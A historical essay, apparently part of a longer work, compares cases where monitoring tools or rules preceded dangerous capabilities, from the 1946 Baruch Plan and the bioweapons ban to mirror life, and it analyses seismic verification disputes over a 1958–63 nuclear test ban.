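### Replies from the tools-first side

The INF sensor suggests that early research should aim for inspections that expose fewer secrets. In the bottom row of the table, sending more inspectors does not help, because their ceiling of 55 per cent is below the 75 per cent needed. An agreement becomes possible if the secrets exposed fall from 5 to 2, or if the monitor's own intelligence rises from 35 to 75 per cent. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites improved the superpowers' own intelligence in this way. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded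 in 1972 after overhead photography had improved. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq is a reason for caution.

Trials can also narrow technical disputes, and may well settle them eventually, but governments can disagree for years first. In 1958 the experts at Geneva had data from only one underground nuclear explosion when they agreed on a control system. Five more explosions that autumn produced useful seismic records, and the American interpretation of them reopened the argument. Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963.

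The best reply is Myrdal's, about what governments lose by having nothing ready. She linked the partial test ban of 1963 in a general way to the relaxation that followed the Cuban missile crisis, but saw no special connection between the two, since a crisis over missiles in Cuba should have led to an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons to new territories. She suggested that governments signed a test ban because it was the measure closest to ready. If so, politics made an agreement possible, and earlier preparation determined which one governments signed. Myrdal wanted governments to start "paving the way" for later measures at once rather than wait for better relations.

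### Where the two views disagree about the facts

Much of the disagreement depends on what governments do after monitoring improves. If those that blamed poor monitoring then sign an agreement, or at least ask for less, their objections were probably sincere and early technical work was worth doing. If they find new objections, Myrdal's charge looks right. It also matters whether tools built in hostile years are still usable when relations improve, and whether negotiators adopt them or start again.

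The secrecy argument depends on how much each tool revealed that the rival didn't already know, and whether the rival used it. A hotline reveals very little, while an inspector in a missile factory may reveal a great deal, so it could make sense to build some tools early and leave others until there is an agreement. The claim that these tools create false assurance is the hardest to test, because it requires evidence that a government with a working hotline or data exchange postponed limits it would otherwise have pursued, and officials seldom write down that sort of reasoning.

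## What happened when tools or rules came before the capability

The tools-first view mainly recommends preparing for a danger before it arrives, and governments or scientists have tried this in at least six cases. Few are pure examples of building tools first. The United States already had the atomic bomb when it proposed international control in 1946, so the plan preceded the capability only for other countries. Several governments had made germ weapons before they agreed to ban them in 1972, although nobody had yet made one by genetic engineering. The joint warning centre of 1999 dealt with missiles that had existed for decades, and came early only for the Y2K computer fault, whose date was known. In some cases the parties wrote a rule but built no tool.

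| Case | Tool proposed | Tool first working | Capability in use | Limit agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 1944–46 | Never | 1945 (United States), 1949 (Soviet Union) | None |
| Weapons in Antarctica | 1958–59 | 1961 | Naval exercise in 1946–47, nuclear weapons never | 1959 |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | 1966, for the Moon only | 1967, for the Moon only | No known case | 1963 (UN resolution), 1967 (treaty) |
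| Biological weapons | 1969 | Never | Before 1945, engineered strains by the 1980s | 1972 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1976 | 1972–73 (laboratory), 1982 (first drug) | 1974 (pause), 1976 (guidelines) |
| Year 2000 warning centre | 1999 | December 1999 | Missiles since the 1950s, date change on 1 January 2000 | None sought |
| Permanent warning centre | 1998 | Never | Missiles since the 1950s | None sought |
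| Mirror life | From 2024 | Not yet | Not yet | Nothing binding by November 2026 |

### Atomic energy in 1946

Scientists raised the problem of controlling the atomic bomb before it existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating joint control. Roosevelt mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how such warnings became American policy, which then failed.

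The most detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants wrote for the State Department. They assumed inspection would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended. The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any country with such a plant of its own would then be in violation, whatever it intended. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

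Under the plan, states could still run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which experts of the time believed could not be used in a bomb. Denaturing does not work, so if governments had adopted the plan, its rules for peaceful use would have relied on a technical mistake.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan, and Baruch rewrote it. His version, presented to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, left mining to private companies and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no great power could veto. A survey of Soviet uranium would come first, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to "reveal her only two cards immediately", meaning its technical progress and its ore. If the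 process then broke down, the United States would still have its bombs and would know much more about potential Soviet targets.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet plan, which reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Each side had therefore proposed an order in which the other took the first risk, which is a reason to doubt that either plan reflected a considered view about tools and politics.

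On 30 December the commission voted ten to none for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto because Moscow could block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after Hiroshima. By then the American stockpile had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100.

One explanation is that Baruch negotiated badly. He fought hardest over the veto, although Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that it hardly mattered, because after a serious violation the other states could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. He also oversold the issue at home, which made it difficult to compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better negotiator would have done much better and call the failure "overdetermined". Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb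 by August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked good uranium, and many officials in Washington expected the American monopoly to last for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb, at a time when several American generals favoured striking first. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

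Their conclusion seems right, though they warn that historians have written much less about the Soviet side. They can imagine success only with drastic changes, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the Soviet Union accepting a junior place in the world. This case mostly supports the politics-first side, but nobody built the Authority, so the case does not show how a working tool would have performed. Some of the design work was also useful later, since Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the Baruch Plan with a legacy in nuclear safeguards.

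### Antarctica and outer space

The twelve states that signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959 had all taken part in Antarctic research during the International Geophysical Year, a joint scientific programme of 1957–58. They agreed to use the continent only for peaceful purposes and banned military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there. They also gave one another far stronger inspection rights than the superpowers would then accept at home. Each state can send observers "at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica", including stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading, without approval from the host or any international body. The parties must also tell one another in advance about expeditions and stations.

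The Antarctic Treaty took effect in 1961, and by early 1964 American observers were visiting foreign stations, including Soviet ones. Inspectors since then have complained about waste, fuel storage and safety, but have not found a weapons programme. The treaty's military ban also held in 1982, when Britain and Argentina, two signatories with overlapping claims in Antarctica, fought over the Falkland Islands and South Georgia. Both kept the fighting north of the treaty area.

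A rival explanation, which is mostly persuasive, is that few states wanted to put weapons in Antarctica. But there was some military interest. The United States Navy had sent about 4,700 men south for an exercise in 1946–47, and in 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. The Hope Bay dispute was about territory, and the treaty dealt with it by freezing all claims, so that nothing a state did in Antarctica could strengthen or weaken its case. Without this political settlement, a visit by foreign observers might have looked like a challenge to ownership.

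Inspection also carried unusually little risk of exposing valuable secrets, a risk that can block agreements elsewhere. An observer at a Soviet weather station in Antarctica learned almost nothing that would help in a war, so Moscow could allow inspections there that it refused around its own missile sites.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a useful comparison because it provides for inspection on the Moon but not in orbit. It bans its parties from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. Parties must open their stations and vehicles on the Moon to one another, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice, but no government has used this right to inspect. They have no right to inspect objects in orbit, where a bomb was much more likely to be placed. Radar can track a satellite's path but cannot reveal what is inside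 it.

The ban on bombs in orbit has nevertheless held as far as anyone knows. American officials had concluded by 1963 that such bombs would be expensive, inaccurate and hard to control compared with missiles on land. Because the Soviet Union would gain little by breaking a ban, they were willing to accept one they could not fully check. That year the United Nations General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the treaty later made this binding.

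The Soviet Union tested the limits of the treaty with a missile that would put its warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it had completed one circuit. This let it approach the United States from the south and avoid the northern warning radars. In November 1967, weeks after the treaty took effect, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara revealed the tests and said that they did not violate it, since the weapon did not make a full orbit. The Soviet Union kept the system in service from 1969 to 1983. The treaty's wording did not prevent a military use that appealed to one party, and inspectors would not have helped because the dispute was about what the rule covered.

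The demand for weapons in orbit may now be rising. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a satellite that could carry a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites. Russia denied it, and that April vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Other governments have no right to inspect a satellite before launch, so they can rely only on their own intelligence.

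### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, shows what can happen when a rule has no tool for checking compliance and a powerful party wants the weapon. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. A 1969 British draft would have let the United Nations Secretary-General investigate some complaints, but the final text left this out.

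The United States had already given up biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, after advisers told him that germs were slow and unpredictable in war and could give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten a superpower. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon reasoned that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons anyway. The United States therefore lost little by signing, and it did not insist on inspection.

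The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that held the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that hid a large part of an expanding weapons programme. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used new genetic engineering methods to make plague and other bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government asked for an explanation under the convention but could not force an inspection, and the Soviet account remained the official one until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

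Inspectors would have had a hard time preventing all this, because the fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. But there is some evidence that visits help. After a senior scientist from Biopreparat defected in 1989, British and American experts toured four of its sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but they still saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, including a chamber for testing the explosive dispersal of germs.

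Moscow almost certainly would not have signed in 1972 if the convention had required such visits. The choice was probably between a weak convention and none, and Soviet officials who wanted the weapons would have built them either way. Some of them also wrongly assumed that the Americans were still cheating. A treaty without inspection gave them no way to discover their mistake, so the lack of inspection may have done some harm even on the Soviet side.

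### Recombinant DNA

The scientists who set rules for recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) were dealing with colleagues rather than enemies. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria related to those in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put off the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues had used methods that many laboratories could adopt to show that bacteria could copy foreign genes.

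In July 1974 Berg and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxin genes, and the other would put DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to form an advisory committee and write guidelines. Nobody could enforce the pause, but scientists seem to have respected it almost everywhere.

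About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match containment to their guess at each experiment's risk. The NIH guidelines of June 1976 turned this into two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where people followed good practice, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks and glove boxes. Biological containment used bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. In the middle grade, EK2, no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive there. Researchers could use less of one kind of containment if they used more of the other. To clone random pieces of primate DNA, for example, they could use a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria, or a P3 laboratory with bacteria that had passed further tests.

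The enfeebled bacteria did not exist when the participants at Asilomar decided to rely on them. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, needed more than a year to produce a strain that qualified. It depended on chemicals that are scarce in the gut, and bile killed it. A political agreement created the demand for this tool and engineers then delivered it quickly, so the case does not fit either view neatly.

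The system's coordination tool was the review of experiments by committees at each institution and by the advisory committee at NIH. Review caught some breaches, though not always by itself. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it. They said they destroyed the results and started again with an approved carrier. A journalist at *Science* made the breach public. NIH could withdraw a laboratory's money, a power that no international inspector has over a state. The guidelines did not cover private companies, but they mostly chose to follow them.

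NIH began to relax the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. The work caused no epidemic. Containment may be the reason, but it is more likely that the danger was smaller than the scientists had feared, because no harm appeared after the rules were loosened either. The rules were also easy to follow, because they mostly specified how researchers could do the experiments they wanted to do, and a laboratory that waited a year or two could usually go ahead.

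Critics mainly objected to what the organisers left out. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the meeting at the start that it would set aside biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. The agenda was laboratory safety, which biologists felt competent to settle among themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The activist group Science for the People wanted laboratory workers and the public to have a say, and the historian Susan Wright later argued that the narrow definition of the problem protected the scientists' control over their own research.

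The narrow agenda probably made quick agreement possible. Participants who disagreed about human genetic engineering could still agree, over four days, on containment measures such as airlocks. But the omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building a secret weapons programme to use the same methods. A discussion of accidents in well-intentioned research could not address that threat.

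### The Year 2000 warning centre

Many old computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that these machines would misread 2000 as 1900. In March 1999 the American deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told Congress that he did not expect such a fault to make Russia launch missiles, but that "Russian computer screens could go blank", according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999). A Russian commander with a blank screen might fear an attack. The Pentagon therefore offered to put Russian officers in a room in Colorado with American data on missile launches around the world.

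Relations were poor because NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo from March to June that year. The defence ministers still signed a joint statement on 13 September, while William Cohen, the American defence secretary, was visiting Moscow. According to SpaceDaily, it was his first visit there since the strain over Kosovo. For a few weeks around New Year, Russian and American officers sat side by side watching the same screens. The feared false alarm did not happen. In the most serious military failure of the night, an American ground station that processed pictures from spy satellites stopped working for several hours.

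The centre was built and used, but nothing happened that would have tested it, so there is no sign that it changed what either government did. We can learn more from it about how such tools get built. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*, American officials had struggled for years to interest Russia in this kind of cooperation and hoped that the temporary room would lead to a permanent one in Moscow.

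It nearly did. Clinton and Yeltsin had announced the idea of sharing warning data in September 1998, before the plan for Colorado. On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center. One of its purposes, according to the text published as the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), was to limit the consequences of a false warning of attack. The two militaries planned to finish the centre within a year, for $7 million, in a renovated schoolhouse north of Moscow, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). It would expand in phases, and by the end of the third it was to cover launches by other countries too, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

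The centre never opened. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* described the project as "potentially pathbreaking, yet currently non-operational". The immediate obstacles were small, mainly who would pay Russian taxes on the equipment and who would be liable for accidents. Governments that badly wanted the centre could have solved them. Soon afterwards the United States and Russia were also quarrelling over American missile defence.

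The temporary centre had several advantages that the permanent one lacked. It had a fixed deadline, it was in the United States, and it would close within weeks, so neither military had to worry much about what the other would learn over time. Russia mostly received data and shared little of its own, whereas the permanent centre would have needed continuous data from both sides. Good relations alone cannot explain why only the temporary centre opened, because relations were arguably worse in 1999, when it was built, than in June 2000, when the presidents signed the agreement for the permanent one.

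### Mirror life

Mirror life is the only one of these cases in which nobody has the capability yet. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria mostly work by fitting the shape of their target, so they might fail against a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems.

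A group of scientists mentioned the danger of mirror organisms in *Science* in 1992, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. No one studied it thoroughly until December 2024, when 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in the same journal, along with a long technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, without compelling evidence that the danger was not extraordinary. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) puts the ability to create them at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years.

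Some of the parts for a mirror cell already exist. Andreev (2026) reported in *Слишком опасно* ("Too dangerous"), for the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, that Chinese laboratories have made mirror versions of the enzymes that copy DNA and RNA. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains the worry that someone who could assemble an ordinary cell from parts might be able to do the same with mirror parts.

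By late 2026 there was wide agreement that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but there was little to stop anyone from doing so. There was no treaty, no inspection and no standing channel between governments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe had accepted the warning, including several who had once hoped to make mirror bacteria. Ireland found no group known to be working on a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Some American funders had refused to support the work, and Britain's main public research funder had issued guidance. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four chairs include the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, was still preparing its recommendations.

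Scientists who agree about the mirror organism disagree about the steps towards it. Many of those steps are useful, since mirror molecules last longer in the body and could make good drugs. One possible red line is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror one could make mirror proteins in quantity. At a National Academies workshop in 2026, one speaker thought the mirror ribosome might be where to stop, while another called it "currently premature" to settle on measures for reducing the risk. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that at a Geneva panel that year, Gérard Escher favoured a few narrow red lines over broad rules meant to anticipate every danger.

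A contribution to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for a much wider margin. Its reasoning is that terrorists and rogue states would need legitimate laboratories to do most of the science first, so the rules should stop those laboratories well short of creating mirror life, even if that means giving up some useful medicine. This works only if the rules stop research early enough that nobody could finish the work alone, and finishing it gets easier as biotechnology improves.

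Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that waiting would be a mistake, because they expect few reliable early signs and the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. A hotline for reporting an escaped mirror bacterium could come too late to help much. They want the United States to work with China first, through open scientific collaboration, shared risk assessments and early norms, and to commit clearly to not making mirror life, whatever others do. Monitoring and verification come in a second line of effort. They would therefore seek a common judgement first and build most of the checking system around it, even though the danger is still hypothetical.

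### Did the tools hold, or did nobody want the capability?

The restraint agreements can be sorted by whether an important party strongly wanted what they forbade and whether a working tool supported the rule. This comparison excludes the two warning centres because they were not meant to limit anything.

| | Working tool | No working tool |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | Antarctica: the ban held | Bombs in orbit: the ban has held so far. Mirror life: informal restraint has held so far |
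| Strong demand | Recombinant DNA: the rules held until NIH relaxed them | Biological weapons: the Soviet Union broke the ban. Atomic energy: no agreement |

Where demand for a capability was weak, restraint lasted with or without inspectors, so it is hard to credit the Antarctic inspections with keeping weapons out. Only the recombinant DNA rules held despite strong demand, and they allowed most of what scientists wanted and were backed by a funder that could punish scientists who broke them. In none of these cases did a state give up a weapon it badly wanted because of a tool built in advance. That has not really been tested, since the one serious attempt, in 1946, ended before the tool existed.

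Demand also depends partly on what a government thinks its rivals are doing, and this is the best argument for coordination tools. Argentina, Britain and Chile might each have wanted a military base in Antarctica if they had suspected the others of building one. The right to inspect may have prevented those suspicions. Soviet officials, by contrast, believed that the Americans still had germ weapons. Nobody knows how much difference inspection rights made in Antarctica, because a suspicion that never arose leaves no record.

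Governments also sign early bans most readily when they do not want the weapon being banned. Nixon renounced germ weapons more than two years before the United States signed the ban on them, and American officials accepted a ban on bombs in orbit after deciding that missiles were better. Many early bans are therefore easy cases, and their success rate is a poor guide to whether a ban would work on a weapon that promised a large advantage.

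Mirror life looks like another easy case for now. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage, and the WHO thinks chemists could supply mirror molecules for medicine without mirror bacteria. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues can imagine people who would still want it, because they reject the warnings, trust their own containment or think they could control it as a weapon. The Soviet programme employed people who thought they could control its weapons, and the convention that was supposed to stop them had no inspectors to send.

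## Whether better monitoring could have banned all nuclear tests in 1963

In 1958, scientists designed a network for monitoring a nuclear test ban, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued over it for five years before they agreed on any limit. The treaty the three countries signed in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, where the network was most needed. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a full ban was impossible in 1963 because Washington and Moscow disagreed about how to verify its underground part. Better monitoring might have produced a full ban if that disagreement was the real obstacle, but it would have changed little if the disagreement was mainly an excuse.

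### Detecting an explosion and identifying it

A nuclear explosion buried deep enough releases no debris into the air, so the only sign of it at a distance is the shaking of the ground. The fastest waves, called P-waves, travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. A seismometer records when they arrive and how far the ground moves, and a seismologist can use arrival times from several stations to work out roughly where the waves started.

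A station can detect any event whose signal stands out from the ground's constant trembling. But earthquakes make P-waves too, and Richards and Zavales estimate that about ten a day are as strong as the first fully contained underground test. Analysts therefore have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, then decide what sort of event it was.

In 1958 the experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. A clear downward start at one station therefore rules out an explosion. Upward starts at every station do not prove that a bomb went off, because there may have been no station where the ground first moved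 down. The method also relied on the beginning of the signal, which is often too faint to read.

### The Conference of Experts

When scientists from both blocs met in Geneva on 1 July 1958, their only records of an underground nuclear explosion came from RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada the previous September. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, had announced that nobody detected RAINIER more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. But that record contains many other signals of similar size within the same 24 hours, so an analyst who didn't already know when the test took place could hardly have picked it out.

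The experts agreed fairly easily that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal tests in the air, and that underwater sound would reveal tests at sea. The need to detect underground tests determined how many monitoring stations the world would need, and the delegations at first disagreed widely on the number.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, spaced to detect tests in the air, and wanted existing earthquake observatories to cover underground tests. Western scientists objected that observatory staff could make an upward movement appear as a downward one on the record by swapping a few wires. Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and the future defence secretary Harold Brown, calculated how many stations it would take to detect one-kiloton explosions, the smallest tests they wanted to catch. They found that the network would need about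 650 stations for five of them to record a clear first movement from 90 per cent of events that strong. Both sides accepted a compromise from William Penney, who led the British delegation, of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. This network would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons, but only a small share of those equivalent to one kiloton.

The Soviet Union conceded more at Geneva than its earlier refusal to hold technical talks would suggest. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account in the CIA's files, Scoville listed three political concessions: Moscow agreed to let foreign observers fly on Soviet aircraft collecting air samples over its territory, to accept 15 to 20 monitoring posts in the country with at least 30 staff each, and, in principle, to let inspectors visit the sites of suspicious events. He concluded that Moscow had no plan to cheat at the time,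 partly because its delegation had pressed for a more sensitive system than the West wanted. This is good evidence for Eisenhower's view that technical talks could make a political agreement easier.

The experts estimated that the network would leave between 20 and 100 events a year unidentified at five kilotons or above, but they did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviets wanted each case decided by a control commission where every member had a veto. Scoville expected that inspectors would have to search for recently used mine shafts and, if suspicion was very high, drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

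On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed to begin negotiating a ban on 31 October and to stop testing for a year from that date. All three powers fitted in a long series of tests before then.

### The HARDTACK II revision

The American series, HARDTACK II, included several underground explosions, and their seismic records upset the agreement. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that tests would be harder to identify than the experts had thought. American seismologists had cut their estimate of RAINIER's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, which mattered because weaker earthquakes are more common. They had also decided that the first movement had to be three times as large as the background noise to be readable, rather than twice. By their new estimate, Penney's network would reach its 90 per cent mark at about 20 kilotons instead of five.

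John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, expected the Soviets to see this as a "breach of faith", according to a record in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Soviet diplomats called it a diversion and refused to discuss the new data for most of the year. An early technical agreement can become a problem if one side treats it as a settled bargain and the other treats it as a first estimate.

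Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, then gave Congress a much more alarming estimate, that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the right number was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the mistake to several estimates that all erred in the same direction. Romney thought that about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, but the true number is nearer 7,500. He thought Penney's network would be reliable only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but even a sparser one can reach 3 or 3.5. He also underestimated how strong a signal an explosion of a given size would produce.

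Still, nobody in 1959 could have reduced the number to zero just by calculating correctly. If Romney's only mistake had been his count of earthquakes, and the count was equally wrong everywhere, correcting it would have reduced his range to roughly 40 to 190. Much of the remaining improvement came from methods that seismologists did not yet have. They learned during the 1960s that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes with similar P-waves, and comparing the two kinds of wave worked far better than looking for the first movement.

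Burr and Montford note that the Air Force office behind the revision had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Soviets rightly challenged its figures, and some Air Force scientists had doubts too, but the work was so highly classified that several years passed before a review found the mistake.

### Hiding a test in a cavity

Early in 1959 Albert Latter, Richard's brother and a physicist at the RAND Corporation, presented a theory of how to cheat on a test ban. A bomb in an ordinary tunnel crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb hung in a large enough cavity, the rock would only flex and spring back, and much less of the energy would leave as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. According to Barth, this meant the network could miss an explosion 20 times as powerful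 as the Hiroshima bomb.

Latter opposed a test ban, and the research had been suggested by Edward Teller, the physicist who led the scientific opposition to a ban. But Hans Bethe, who strongly supported a ban, checked the theory and helped present it to the Soviets in late 1959. Bethe thought they seemed stunned that Americans considered them capable of cheating on such a scale. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to break it. They eventually conceded that the theory was sound, but said nobody had shown it could work in practice.

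That was a fair reply, since a panel of American scientists had already suggested that a country that cheated could probably reduce the apparent yield only about tenfold. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the basic idea, but the reduction was less than 300-fold. A later project planned to dig a cavity for a test of just 100 tons, which was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity.

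Decoupling was nevertheless a very useful argument for opponents of a ban, because no seismic network could fully rule out muffled tests. Even if a network could detect every event of magnitude 3, a test muffled 300-fold at the main Soviet site could have reached about 23 kilotons undetected, according to a formula seismologists later derived for that site. With tenfold muffling, the limit would have been about a quarter of a kiloton. Whether a ban looked enforceable thus depended heavily on how much a test could be muffled, which no one had measured with a nuclear explosion.

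### What a limit of magnitude 4.75 would have meant

In February 1960 the United States proposed to avoid the problem of small underground tests by leaving them out of the treaty. The treaty would ban all tests in the air and at sea, and underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more. The Soviet Union accepted that threshold in March, on condition that both sides also stopped smaller tests for a time.

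Magnitude is logarithmic, so each whole unit represents a tenfold change in the size of the waves. To convert the limit into an explosive yield, American officials apparently used a formula that Romney published that year, m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. Setting m to 4.75 gives log Y = (4.75 − 3.9) × 3/2 = 1.275, or a yield of about 19 kilotons.

At the site in East Kazakhstan where the Soviets later did most of their underground testing, the same limit would have corresponded to a very different yield, about 2.5 kilotons. Seismologists published the formula m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for this site in 1992, which gives log Y = (4.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 0.4 at the limit. The table also includes the formulas that the two delegations defended at the technical talks of late 1959, and a later one for Nevada.

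| Formula | Origin | Yield at magnitude 4.75 | Magnitude of a 5-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | Romney, 1960 | 19 kilotons | 4.4 |
| 3.65 + log Y | American delegation, 1959 | 13 kilotons | 4.3 |
| 4.2 + (2/3) log Y | Soviet delegation, 1959 | 7 kilotons | 4.7 |
| 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, published 1981 | 11 kilotons | 4.5 |
| 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | East Kazakhstan, published 1992 | 2.5 kilotons | 5.0 |

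The delegations of 1959 had fitted their formulas to the same few explosions. The Soviets left out readings from stations at distances where a layer deep in the Earth weakens seismic waves, which raised their average, while the Americans kept every reading. For a one-kiloton test in Nevada, the later formula gives a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly midway between the American 3.65 and the Soviet 4.2. The comparison is rough because the two sides disagreed about which magnitude scale to use, but it suggests that neither invented its figures.

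Even the Soviet formula was too pessimistic about detecting tests at the Soviet site. American officials worried about secret tests there of up to 19 kilotons, but at the magnitude limit they had chosen, the network would have detected anything above 2.5 kilotons. Neither government knew that the limit would also have let the United States test at about four times the yield allowed to the Soviet Union. If they had signed a treaty with that limit in 1960, the first few years of testing would probably have started a dispute about fairness.

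There were early hints that the ground mattered this much. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter refused to believe the report without more details. In December 1961 GNOME, a three-kiloton American test in New Mexico salt, produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton test in Nevada. Joint experiments might have settled the matter sooner. Both governments accepted the idea in 1960, but they could not agree on safeguards to keep the nuclear explosions in those experiments from also serving as weapons tests.

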